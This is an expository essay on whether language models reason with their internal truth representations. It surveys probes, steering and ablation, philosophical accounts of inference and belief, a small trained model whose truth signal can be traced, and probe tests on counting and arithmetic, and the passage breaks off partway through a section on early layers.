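# Do language models reason with their internal truth representations? What would count as evidence

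## Truth directions, and what it would mean to reason with one

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. It does this by computing with long lists of numbers. Researchers have found that when a model processes simple factual statements, the numbers for true statements and the numbers for false ones tend to fall in different regions. A truth direction is the line that runs from the false region to the true one. With it, an observer can often tell whether a statement is true from these numbers alone.

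Whether and how the model uses this information is a separate question. A person who believes that the last train leaves at eleven will conclude that getting home at midnight will take a taxi. A truth value inside a language model might play the same role, so that changing it would change the model's conclusions. It might instead affect only the answers to direct "true or false?" questions, or it might affect nothing, even though researchers can detect it.

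### Activations and probes

A model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The model's layers then revise these vectors one after another. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. At each layer, a mechanism called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network revises each token's vector separately (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). Information never flows from later tokens to earlier ones, and the model predicts the next token using only the last token's vector at the last layer. So the truth of an early sentence can affect a later one only if some layer carries information about it to the later tokens.

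A probe is a small classifier, separate from the model, that receives an activation and guesses some property of the text. To build a truth probe, a researcher runs the model on statements with known labels, records the activation at the last token of each, and fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

comes out near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. Here $h$ is the activation and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. An even simpler recipe needs no fitting. It takes the average activation of the true statements and subtracts the average activation of the false ones:

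$$\theta = \frac{1}{n_T}\sum_{i \in \text{true}} h_i \; - \; \frac{1}{n_F}\sum_{j \in \text{false}} h_j$$

This is the difference-in-means direction, which some papers call the mass-mean direction. To classify a new statement, the researcher measures how far its activation lies along $\theta$ and checks which side of the midpoint it falls on.

Suppose activations had two numbers instead of thousands, and true statements averaged (2, 1) while false ones averaged (−2, 1). The difference-in-means direction is then (4, 0). Only the first number separates true statements from false ones, so a new statement with activation (1.5, 3) counts as true.

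Truth is easy to confuse with plausibility and validity. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false but plausible, since many people would guess it. Validity is a property of arguments, not single statements. "All birds can fly; penguins are birds; so penguins can fly" is valid because the conclusion would have to be true if both premises were, even though the conclusion is in fact false. A model that gives good answers about arguments may be responding to truth, plausibility or validity.

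### Three ways to intervene

A successful probe shows that the information can be extracted from the model's activations. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers change the activations while the model runs and check whether its output changes.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation, giving $h' = h + \alpha\theta$. With $\alpha = -1$, the activation (1.5, 3) becomes (−2.5, 3), well inside the false region. Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction. If $\hat\theta$ is the direction scaled to length one, then $h' = h - (h \cdot \hat\theta)\,\hat\theta$, and the example becomes (0, 3), which is neither true nor false. Zero is the midpoint here only because the two averages balance around it, which they need not do in real models. An interchange intervention replaces the value along the direction with the value from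 another run. If a false statement in that run had the activation (−1.8, 0), copying its first number would give (−1.8, 3). The copied value is at least one that the model produces by itself, whereas a large steering step can move an activation to where no ordinary text would put it.

### Why a stored truth value is not yet an inference

In Lewis Carroll's dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (*Mind*, 1895), the Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but refuses to accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to grant that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise grants this and still refuses the conclusion. Each further "if" that Achilles adds becomes another premise, and this can go on forever. Someone can accept both P and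 "if P then Q" without inferring Q, because inferring is something one does with premises, and adding another premise is no substitute for doing it.

A language model could be in the Tortoise's position. Its activations for P and for "if P then Q" could both lie on the true side without affecting its activation for Q. For the model to infer Q from them, its weights must implement an operation that takes the first two values as input and produces the third, or produces an answer that depends on it. A probe that always classified P and the conditional correctly would be no evidence that this operation exists. Finding Q on the true side would not settle the matter either, since the model may have learned Q separately.

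Carroll's Tortoise draws no conclusion at all. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, described a less extreme case, in which a state contributes to inferences, but only a few. He called a state "subdoxastic" if it helps to cause beliefs without being one. For example, English speakers can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but most cannot state the rules they go by. Suppose, as Stich does for the sake of argument, that a speaker's language system stores a certain rule r, and that the speaker comes to believe that if r, then the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. Someone who *believed* r would probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, but the stored rule and the new belief will not lead the speaker to that conclusion. Stich called beliefs "inferentially promiscuous" because almost any belief, combined with suitable others, can help lead to almost any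 other, whereas the stored rule leads to little besides judgements about grammar.

A truth direction could be like that rule. The model might use it only to answer "true" or "false", or might also use it in one familiar kind of inference and no others. In the second case, Stich would accept that the process is inference, since he rejects the principle that only beliefs enter into inference, but he would deny that the state is a belief. One positive result with one familiar rule would therefore be weak evidence that the state is a belief. The Chomsky conditional is a better pattern for a test, because the speaker cannot have a ready-made link from r to that conclusion. Stich's second mark of belief, conscious access, is of little help with a language model, but an experiment can at least look for inferential isolation.

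A step from one thought to the next may look like an inference but be an association. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, argue that language models, if they think at all, only associate. In an association, one representation triggers another because the two are linked, as PARIS triggers FRANCE. They consider a transition probably associative if the only things that directly change it are extinction (presenting one item repeatedly without the other) and counterconditioning (attaching an opposite value to it), while reasons have no effect. They class further pre-training as extinction and fine-tuning on human ratings as counterconditioning. They also hold that chatting with a model does not count as giving it reasons, though they admit that this case is tricky. This seems the weakest part of the argument, because a correction in the prompt often does change the answers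 that depended on the mistake.

Whoever is right about chatting, the distinction yields a prediction. An association from "reptile" to "cold-blooded" depends on the concept coming up, so it should fire after "the animal is not a reptile" nearly as readily as after "the animal is a reptile". Gottlieb and colleagues also point out that association could connect whole propositions without their logical structure affecting the transition. So finding that a model represents both premise and conclusion and moves from one to the other would not be enough to show that it reasons. The truth value of the premise would also have to affect the transition.

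Philosophers disagree about what else inference requires. Paul Boghossian holds that the thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum require a formal rule that is part of the mind's architecture, while Cameron Buckner treats inference as a refined form of association, with no sharp divide between the two. Engineers also use "inference" to mean running a trained model, and *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) argues that "reasoning" in these systems is not meaningfully separate from inference under uncertainty. An experiment on truth directions can leave most of this open, because the question of whether the computation draws on the premise's truth value arises under all of these descriptions.

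### Accuracy, coherence and the "commonly believed" objection

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that a representation should meet to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires that what we decode from the representation be mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer, because true beliefs, if a model has any, should help to explain why it performs well. This is difficult to test because researchers can only use statements whose truth nobody seriously disputes, and among those statements truth correlates with many other properties. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) listed some of these properties in an earlier paper, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, including being both true and commonly believed, being both true and easy to verify online,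 and being accepted by the scientific community. A probe that tracked any of these would score just as well as one that tracked truth.

Levinstein and Herrmann had already found probes tracking something other than truth. Probes that scored 81 to 83 percent on scientific facts scored only 37 to 41 percent, worse than guessing, on the negations of those facts. After Levinstein and Herrmann added the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negations rose to only 53 to 60 percent. This defect may be fixable, since *Truth is Universal* addresses it and reports a classifier that separates simple true and false statements with 94 percent accuracy. Including common misconceptions in the labelled data can also help, because a probe that tracks what most people believe should label "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true. But misconceptions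 don't distinguish truth from "accepted by experts" or "found in textbooks", and no labelled set can rule out every such alternative.

Coherence requires that a statement and its negation receive opposite values, that paraphrases receive the same value, and that the scheme extend to combinations such as "A and B". One could hope to find truth by coherence alone, with no labels and so no need for undisputed statements. A method called contrast-consistent search tries this. It takes each question with the answer "yes" and again with the answer "no", and looks for a probe whose two outputs $p^+$ and $p^-$ make the following sum as small as possible:

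$$(p^+ + p^- - 1)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to one, and the second pushes them away from 0.5. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that minimizing these terms cannot single out knowledge. If $f$ is the value of any yes-or-no feature of the questions, a probe that outputs $p^+ = f$ and $p^- = 1 - f$ makes both terms zero, which is a perfect score.

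Their experiments show that this problem occurs in practice. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews and ran them through Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The unsupervised methods' accuracy in classifying whether the review was positive fell to 50 percent, the level of chance, and many of the contrast-consistent probes identified the random word with 100 percent accuracy. When the prompt instead contained the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes detected Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues expect later unsupervised methods to have the same trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from a simulated character's, and "what most people think" might be the opinion of such a character. The theorem does not apply to the difference-in-means direction, which uses labels, but that direction is open to the objection about test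 statements.

The objection matters for reasoning because valid arguments preserve truth but not necessarily common belief. A conclusion that follows from commonly believed statements may be one that nobody has ever thought of. So experiments on inference depend on having a sound truth direction, but they can also help show whether researchers have found one.

The third standard, uniformity, requires that one decoding scheme work across subjects, such as cities and the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against it. Marks and Tegmark, whose work many later experiments build on, found that the truth direction can differ even between affirmative and negated statements about cities.

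### Use

The fourth standard bears most directly on reasoning. The model should tend to use the representation, in a role that suits a belief, to determine its output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a prompt about someone who is leaving the house in the rain, wants to stay dry, and can bring an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model answers that the umbrella is best. If researchers then push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the model switches to the newspaper on the ground that it gives at least some protection, the switch is evidence that the model uses the representation.

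The example is a good one because the model switches to the newspaper, which would be the next best thing if umbrellas did not work. If the model answered "the apple" or produced gibberish, the push would more likely have damaged it than changed its belief. In practice, though, there is no token at which to push the sentence about umbrellas, because that sentence does not appear in the prompt. An experiment would have to state the premise in the prompt or do the much harder work of finding where the model stores unstated knowledge.

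The evidence of use that Herrmann and Levinstein cite from real models comes from a verdict test. Marks and Tegmark gave a model a statement, altered the activations along a candidate truth direction, and measured whether the model then called the statement true or false. The umbrella case is instead an inference test, in which the intervention is on one statement and the measurement is on something else that follows from it. A model could pass a verdict test even if its truth representation were like the stored rule of grammar that Stich describes. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that "we do not yet have comprehensive tests for **use**". They compare belief with the simpler case of grammar, where changing the representation of "People" from plural to singular should change the next word from "are" to "is". But the effects of a belief depend on what else the model is doing, since true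 beliefs help both an honest speaker and a liar, who will say different things.

Their standards overlap with an earlier set. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, is concerned with linguistic properties such as grammatical number, and has three criteria. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. Information is the easy one. The mutual information between the property $Z$ and the activations $h$ is

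$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h),$$

the uncertainty about $Z$ minus the uncertainty that remains once $h$ is known. The average error of a probe, in the usual measure, can never be lower than that remaining uncertainty. A probe with a small enough error therefore guarantees that the information is there.

To establish use, Harding asks whether the model would do worse at the task if its activation carried less information about the property but were otherwise unchanged. Both conditions are hard to meet. Nobody knows how the later layers decode the property, so the intervention has to reduce the information for every plausible decoder. One vector also carries many properties. In "The man with the children [blank] at us", an edit that removes information about grammatical number may also damage the model's information about which noun the verb agrees with, so either loss could cause a wrong answer.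 Likewise, an edit along a truth direction may disturb the model's representation of a sentence's content as well as of its truth value.

Herrmann and Levinstein match Harding's information criterion to their accuracy criterion, and her use criterion to their use criterion. They regard her misrepresentation criterion as redundant because any representation of truth can assign the wrong value. Their coherence and uniformity criteria have no counterpart in her list. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding ties representation too closely to a task, which makes her account less general. That tie is useful for studying reasoning, because a model might represent truth for answering "true or false?" but not for drawing conclusions, and a criterion without tasks would not distinguish the two.

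Some philosophers require less for representation. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) surveys theories of representation, including informational ones, on which to represent something is to carry information about it. On such a theory, a good probe is close to proof that the model represents truth, but it doesn't prove that the model reasons with that representation.

Two studies from 2026 address the question more directly, one using models' activations and the other only their outputs. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models for use, coherence and uniformity. They found that steering along probe directions reliably changes later behaviour, that coherence is moderate, and that probes trained on varied data give directions that hold across subjects. This is good evidence that such directions affect behaviour. Whether it is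 also evidence of reasoning depends on which behaviour changed, because steering may have changed only the model's verdict on the same statement. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, inferred a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and tested whether it predicts the model's responses to new prompts. For highly capable models, it does so well enough that they find it useful to describe these models as having beliefs. A capable model thus behaves, to a fair extent, as if one quantity lay behind many of its answers. Their result does not show that this quantity corresponds to a truth direction or to anything else in the activations.

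### Tarn the reptile

Suppose a prompt contains the sentences "Tarn is a reptile. Reptiles are cold-blooded." Tarn is an invented animal, so a probe can't pick up a common belief about it. In separate runs, the experimenter asks the model about four statements: the premise, the rule, the conclusion "Tarn is cold-blooded", and the unrelated "Copper conducts electricity". The experimenter measures how strongly the model favours "true" over "false" for each, then subtracts the truth direction from the activations at the words of the premise and asks again. The table shows the expected change in each answer.

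| Statement | (a) The truth value feeds inference | (b) The direction only biases yes/no answers | (c) The direction is a by-product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarn is a reptile | Falls | Falls | No change |
| Reptiles are cold-blooded | No change | Falls | No change |
| Tarn is cold-blooded | Loses the support of the premise | Falls, but no more than the unrelated statement | No change |
| Copper conducts electricity | No change | Falls | No change |

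The first row is the verdict test, which cannot separate (a) from (b). The third row is the inference test, and its result has to be compared with the fourth. In case (b) the push might also affect only questions about the premise and move neither the conclusion nor the copper statement. Either way, the conclusion moves no further than a statement that has nothing to do with Tarn. A push that moves a less certain answer will barely shift one the model is almost certain of, such as its answer about copper, so it is better to compare the conclusion with several unrelated statements that start at about the same confidence. In case (c) a probe on the premise will read "false", but only because the experimenter has moved the activation there.

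In case (a) the conclusion loses support but doesn't become false. If Tarn is not a reptile, Tarn may still be a trout, and trout are cold-blooded. Inferring "not cold-blooded" from "not a reptile" is a fallacy called denying the antecedent. Suppose the model gives "Tarn is cold-blooded" a probability of 0.95 with the premise in the prompt, and 0.40 when the prompt does not mention what Tarn is. Suppose also that, without the premise, it gives "Tarn is a reptile" a probability of 0.10. The rule makes all reptiles cold-blooded, so that 0.10 is part of the 0.40. Ruling out reptiles leaves 0.30 out of 0.90, so the probability of the conclusion should fall from 0.95 to about 0.33. A fall to 0.05 would suggest the fallacy, or a general push towards "false". In practice, the simplest benchmark is a run without any intervention, with "Tarn is not a reptile" in the prompt.

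A fall of the right size could still have another cause. The edit might damage the model's representation of the word "reptile" as well as of the sentence's truth, so that the model no longer supports the conclusion because it no longer represents what the premise was about. Asking the model which kind of animal the first sentence mentions would detect this. Another problem is that reptiles and cold blood often appear together in training data, so the model may associate them without using the rule. The rule could instead be "every reptile in this house wears a blue tag", in the spirit of Stich's Chomsky example, because the model can't have learned that association in training.

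We can also run the experiment in the other direction, by starting with a prompt that denies that Tarn is a reptile and pushing the denied premise towards true. This gives a more precise prediction, because the rule and a true premise together require the conclusion, whereas a false premise leaves it open. A model that reasons with the truth value should now be nearly as confident in "Tarn wears a blue tag" as if the prompt had said that Tarn is a reptile.

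## A small trained model in which the truth direction is known to be used

In a large model, it is very hard to trace how a truth value passes through the weights and affects predictions. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, built a model small enough to trace this. It has one layer and is trained on text made up only of subjects and their attributes. It learns to separate true statements from false ones, and the difference affects its next prediction. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that a model would learn this because, in ordinary text, true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. They call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis.

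### Two facts, both true or both random

Each training text has four tokens: a subject $x$, an attribute $y$, a second subject $x'$ and a second attribute $y'$. An example is "the capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". Every subject has one correct attribute, written $g(x)$. With probability $\rho$ the program that generates the data gives both subjects their correct attributes. Otherwise it draws both attributes at random. It picks the two subjects independently, so the only connection between the two pairs is that their attributes are either both correct or both drawn at random.

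Suppose there are 20 attributes and $\rho$ is 0.8. A model that has memorised the facts but ignores the first one should give "British" a probability of 0.8 + 0.2/20 = 0.81. By checking the first fact it can do much better. After "Paris" it should go up to about 0.99, because a random draw would rarely have hit the right answer. After "Rome" it should go down to 0.05, because the second attribute must then be random too. With a large number of attributes, the average saving in prediction loss approaches

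$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits. That is a full bit at $\rho = 0.5$ but only about 0.08 bits at $\rho = 0.99$, so the incentive is weak when nearly all the text is true.

### How the weights compute truth

In the version they analyse mathematically, Ravfogel and colleagues use 20 subjects and 20 attributes and give each token its own coordinate, so that no two embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens) overlap. An activation has 83 coordinates: 40 input coordinates that record which tokens the model has seen, 3 for position, and 40 output coordinates that serve as scores for the next token. Attention is fixed and uniform, so each token receives the average of the messages from itself and all earlier tokens. A value matrix $W$ determines each token's message. Training changes only $W$, which starts at zero.

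The matrix fills up in blocks, in this order:

1. Each subject learns to raise the output coordinate of its correct attribute, so "the capital of France" raises "Paris". This is plain recall. The position coordinates learn at the same time whether a subject or an attribute should come next.
2. Each subject then learns to subtract its own input coordinate, and each attribute to subtract its own output coordinate.
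3. Last, each attribute learns to add the input coordinate of the subject it belongs to, so "Paris" adds "the capital of France".

Apart from position, the finished messages are

$$We_x = -\alpha_1 e_x + \beta_1 u_{g(x)}, \qquad We_y = \alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)} - \beta_2 u_y$$

where $e$ stands for an input coordinate, $u$ for an output coordinate, $g^{-1}(y)$ for the subject that $y$ belongs to, and the coefficients are positive. If $y$ is the correct attribute of $x$, the two messages have opposite signs on the same coordinates and cancel, wholly or in part. If $y$ is wrong, they fall on different coordinates and nothing cancels. A false pair therefore leaves a longer vector behind than a true one.

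Layer normalisation divides the activation by this length, so a longer activation produces smaller scores for the next token. Softmax, the last step, converts these scores into probabilities. Smaller scores give a flatter distribution, which means a less confident prediction.

### One true and one false sequence

In this example, all four coefficients are 3 and the messages from the position coordinates are left out. These values make the arithmetic easy and are not the trained ones. At the token for Churchill, attention averages over three tokens, so every 3 in a message becomes a 1. The table gives the activation at that token before normalisation, for a text that begins "capital of France, Paris" and one that begins "capital of France, Rome".

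| Coordinate | After "Paris" | After "Rome" |
|---|---|---|
| Position 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Input: capital of France | 0 | −1 |
| Input: capital of Italy | 0 | 1 |
| Output: Paris | 0 | 1 |
| Output: Rome | 0 | −1 |
| Output: British | 1 | 1 |
| Length of the activation | √2 ≈ 1.41 | √6 ≈ 2.45 |
| Probability of "British" | 94% | 35% |

Recall contributes a 1 for "British" in both columns. The model then divides the vector by its length and multiplies it by a fixed factor, the square root of 83, or about 9.1. After "Paris", "British" gets a score of 6.4 and the other 39 tokens get zero, so "British" has a probability of 94 percent. After "Rome", "British" and "Paris", which is left over from the first question, both score 3.7 and get 35 percent each. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that this tie holds for any positive coefficients. The mechanism is thus cruder than the ideal predictor, which would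 lower the probability of "British" to 5 percent.

Before normalisation, no linear probe can find the truth value, because the activation is the sum of a part that depends on the subject and a part that depends on the attribute. The activations for France–Paris and Italy–Rome therefore have the same total as those for France–Rome and Italy–Paris, so no flat boundary can separate the two true pairs from the two false ones. After normalisation, the position coordinate is 1/1.41 = 0.71 in the true sequence and 1/2.45 = 0.41 in the false one, so a probe can separate them using this coordinate alone.

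The output scores do not depend on the position coordinate after normalisation. If an experimenter changed it from 0.41 to 0.71 in the false sequence, a probe would classify the sequence as true, but the probability of "British" would stay at 35 percent. We know from the weights that the model uses the truth value, through the cancellation and the length, but in this one-layer version the direction a probe finds can be merely a by-product of that process, so steering along it could fail. With more layers, the model can use the direction itself. In four out of five runs of a three-layer model, the truth signal first formed at the token for $y$, and a later layer then copied it to $x'$, where the model makes its prediction.

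### Memorising first, separating later

Ravfogel and colleagues then dropped most of the simplifications. They trained all the weights, including the embeddings and the attention, on 512 subjects and 512 attributes with $\rho = 0.99$. Within 1,000 batches the model had memorised the facts, and it gave the correct second attribute a probability near 1 whether or not the first fact was true. A linear probe suddenly began to separate true from false only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the probability of the correct attribute on false sequences fell. This order makes sense, since the model can detect that "Rome" is wrong only once it has learned "Paris". As in the hand-analysed version, the separation appeared only after normalisation.

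The pattern in the value matrix does not depend entirely on the assumption that embeddings don't overlap. It was much the same with random embeddings that stayed fixed during training, when there were few facts and many dimensions. With trained embeddings, the pattern partly disappeared and varied more between runs, because the embeddings can themselves store some of the facts. One solution that appeared with trained embeddings works in a similar way, with the messages cancelling when the pair is true.

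The role of false text is less clear. For a simplified model without positions, Ravfogel and colleagues proved that three large training steps produce the main blocks, even if all the text is true. The fixed-attention model learned to separate true from false without training on any false sequences. But when they trained attention as well, a model trained only on true text learned to ignore the first fact, and no truth signal appeared. Making one sequence in a thousand false was enough to restore the signal, after longer training. So co-occurrence explains why a model would keep attending to earlier facts, but it does not create the cancellation.

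### Does true text keep company with true text?

Ravfogel and colleagues looked for evidence in real text, using labels for some 71,000 mentions of events in 2,913 news articles. About 2.1 percent of the mentions were labelled "certainly false". Two mentions from the same article both had this label in 0.09 percent of cases, about twice the 0.044 percent expected by chance. This shows that denied events cluster in articles, but not that false sentences do, because the label marks an event that the text presents as not having happened. The true sentence "the minister did not resign" can contain such an event.

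In an earlier paper, *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed that truthful sources share recognisable features, which a model learns as a "persona". They trained small models on equations in which every operator had a true and a false meaning. Each equation began with the name of an invented author. When some authors were truthful about nearly all operators and others about almost none, probes could predict whether the model's next answer would be true, even for operators the probes had not seen. When each author was truthful about different operators, the probes did worse and their results varied more. Further probes found both the true and the false answer in the activations, whichever author the equation named, which suggests that the model computes both and then selects one. Ravfogel and colleagues remove the authors' names,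 so their model has to judge reliability by checking a fact against what it has memorised.

Both of their assumptions about falsehood, that it is random and that it is rarer than truth, make the task easier. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59 percent of the probability it assigned to all the solutions the generator could produce. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the figure was 48.8 percent, and smaller models showed no preference for the truth either. One other single-rule error was an exception. Krestnikov measured the models' preferences and did not look for truth directions, but popular myths are more like a consistent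 rule than random errors. If myths were as common as facts in the training text, a model could learn from co-occurrence that statements fall into two groups without learning which group is true. "True" in the small model means "usual for this subject", which is close to the "commonly believed" alternative that Levinstein and Herrmann raised.

### Evidence from natural language and pretrained models

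Ravfogel and colleagues next trained small transformers with more standard parts, each on a single relation, using pairs of English sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts such as where a person works. The sentences in each pair were either both true or both false. The same two phases appeared. By the end, the last layer separated true from false almost perfectly, and the models gave the memorised answer less probability on false sequences.

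The researchers also tested Llama 3 8B, a model trained on ordinary text, on sentences about which language a person speaks. The correct language was about four and a half times more probable after two true sentences than after two false ones. The hypothesis predicts this difference, but copying from the prompt could also cause it. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) found in 26 models that a sentence becomes more probable as a continuation when it appears in the prompt, even if it is false. Copying would affect true and false contexts equally if they named the same languages equally often. But if a few languages account for most of the correct answers, true contexts will name the right one more often, and copying alone could make it more probable. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found a related effect in long tasks. The more errors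 researchers put into the record of a model's earlier turns, the less accurate its later turns were, and making the models larger did not help.

They also steered Llama 3 8B, where a probe could tell true sentences from false ones with over 95 percent accuracy in the middle and last layers. At layer 11 they added three times the difference-in-means direction to the activation of every token, and the correct language tended to become more probable, even after false sentences. So the direction affects recall in this model. Because the edit also covered the sentence being completed, the result does not show that the model was using the truth of the earlier sentences. Editing only the tokens of those sentences would test that.

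To see whether the two phases occur in large-scale training, the researchers examined saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from different points in its training. They gave each version statements that came after either true or false context. In the table, the entropy gap is how much more spread out the model's prediction is after false context than after true context. The probe score is the chance that a probe ranks a true context above a false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

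| Training step | Facts recalled | Entropy gap | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.219 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.286 | 0.67 |
| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.421 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.83 |

The phases overlap here, with the gap opening while the model still recalls only a quarter of the facts, perhaps because training keeps introducing new ones. Ravfogel and colleagues also found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where it builds up gradually over many layers. Large models do use normalisation to regulate confidence. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports neurons in the final layer that make predictions less certain through the normalisation scale, with little effect on which token is ranked first. Although this resembles how the small model lowers its confidence, it does not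 show that large models detect falsehood in the same way. Ravfogel and colleagues present their circuit as one possible mechanism and think it unlikely that large models use exactly the same one.

One extension they propose is a model that learns many relations at once, so that "France" has to lead to Paris, the euro and French. Four of the five researchers explored part of this idea in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026). With learned embeddings, a subject's vector can hold the answers for all its relations, and a small network selects the one relevant to the question. The paper covers recall and does not establish how a truth signal would form in such a model.

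### What the truth value does in the small model

In the small model, the truth of one statement changes the prediction about another, and we can follow every step. But the model gets "British" from the weights that link it to Churchill, regardless of the first statement, about France. The truth of the first statement only affects how much probability the model puts on "British", and any other false statement in its place would have lowered that probability by the same amount.

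A reader who finds a mistake in a newspaper and becomes wary of the next article does something similar. This is a kind of inference, from an error to an unreliable source to doubt about the next claim, but it differs from deriving "Tarn wears a blue tag" from "Tarn is a reptile" and "every reptile in this house wears a blue tag". The model could not have learned to derive facts this way from its training data, because neither fact in an example ever follows from the other. Ravfogel and colleagues note that in real text, "A is in B" and "B is in C" together imply "A is in C", while their data contain no such implications.

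The mechanism also complicates the Tarn experiment. Suppose a large model works partly this way, and an experimenter pushes its representation of the premise about Tarn towards false. The model should then also become less confident that copper conducts electricity, because one falsehood makes others more likely. That would look just like a general bias towards answering "false", even though the model was using the premise's truth value. The comparison with unrelated statements removes this effect along with the bias.

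## Do directions found on simple facts also mark conclusions the model must work out?

In the small model, every truth value comes from a memorised fact. But an inference usually ends in a statement the model has not memorised. "Tarn wears a blue tag" is not in any training data, so a model has to work out its truth from the premise and the rule. If models mark recalled facts along one direction and worked-out conclusions along another, a component that reads premises from the first direction cannot use a conclusion as the premise of a further step. The model would need a second component that reads conclusions, or some way to translate between the two directions. Both are possible, but the simplest account, in which the same direction marks truth in premises and conclusions, would be wrong.

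If layer 25 of 32 is the first to represent whether a conclusion is true, only the last seven layers can use that information for further inference, at that token or any later one. Earlier layers can use the conclusion only if the model writes it down, because the written words then enter at the first layer.

Finding the same truth direction for premises and conclusions would still show only that an observer can read both with one probe. The model could have reached the conclusion without using the truth values of the premises.

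### City facts, counting and sums

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) built nine sets of statements that take progressively more steps to check and ran them through two Llama and two Gemma models with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters. At every layer, they trained a linear probe on the last token of statements from one set and tested it on all nine. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. The last column is the share of variation in layer 25 activations that lies along the truth direction.

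| Type of statement | Example | Where truth becomes readable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | Boston is in the United States | Early to middle layers | 17.0% |
| Negated fact | Boston is not in Australia | Early to middle layers | 13.6% |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | Early to middle layers | 29.3% |
| Counting, two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille | Early to middle layers | 3.3% |
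| Counting, five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund | Late, and only partly | 1.1% |
| Counting for two countries | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany and 1 in Greece: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Berlin, Boston | Late, and only partly | 1.1% |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | Late | 1.0% |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | Late | 0.7% |
| Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 | Late, with no clear transition | 0.5% |

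*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports the same order in another model, Gemma 9B, where a probe can read a stated yes-or-no value by layer 4 but can read an inferred one only at much deeper layers.

Poulis and colleagues score probes by AUROC, the ranking score used in the Pythia table, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. From the middle layers on, a probe trained on single city facts works well on negated and paired facts, but its score drops sharply on counting. Training on harder material does not help much. A probe trained on two-city counting scores nearly 1 on that task but about 0.6 on five-city counting. A probe trained on two-operation sums scores about 0.65 on three-operation sums.

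Probes do much worse with three cities than with two, even when trained on the three-city task. With two cities, the model can simply check whether both are in the country, but with three it has to keep a tally. Adding a fourth and fifth city lowers the score only a little further. Because the wording hardly changes, comparing two cities with three isolates the effect of the extra step better than comparing sums with cities does.

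The break could mean that the model marks the conclusion along another direction, or that it has not reached a conclusion at all. Poulis and colleagues did not analyse the model's answers, so we do not know how often Llama 3.1 8B counts five cities correctly in a single pass. If it is often wrong, no probe can match the correct labels, because the activations do not contain the correct answer. A probe trained on five-city counting scores about 0.8, so the activations hold some information that the two-city direction misses, which is weak evidence for a separate direction. Labelling each statement by the model's own answer would give stronger evidence, because the labels would then match the model's conclusion even where it miscounts.

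### Early layers and the effect of being asked

The choice of layer can reverse a result. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on city facts scores close to 0 on their negations, so it ranks nearly every false negation above every true one. A probe that detected only whether the city and country match would do the same, because it would give a low score to a true negation such as "Boston is not in Australia", where they don't match.

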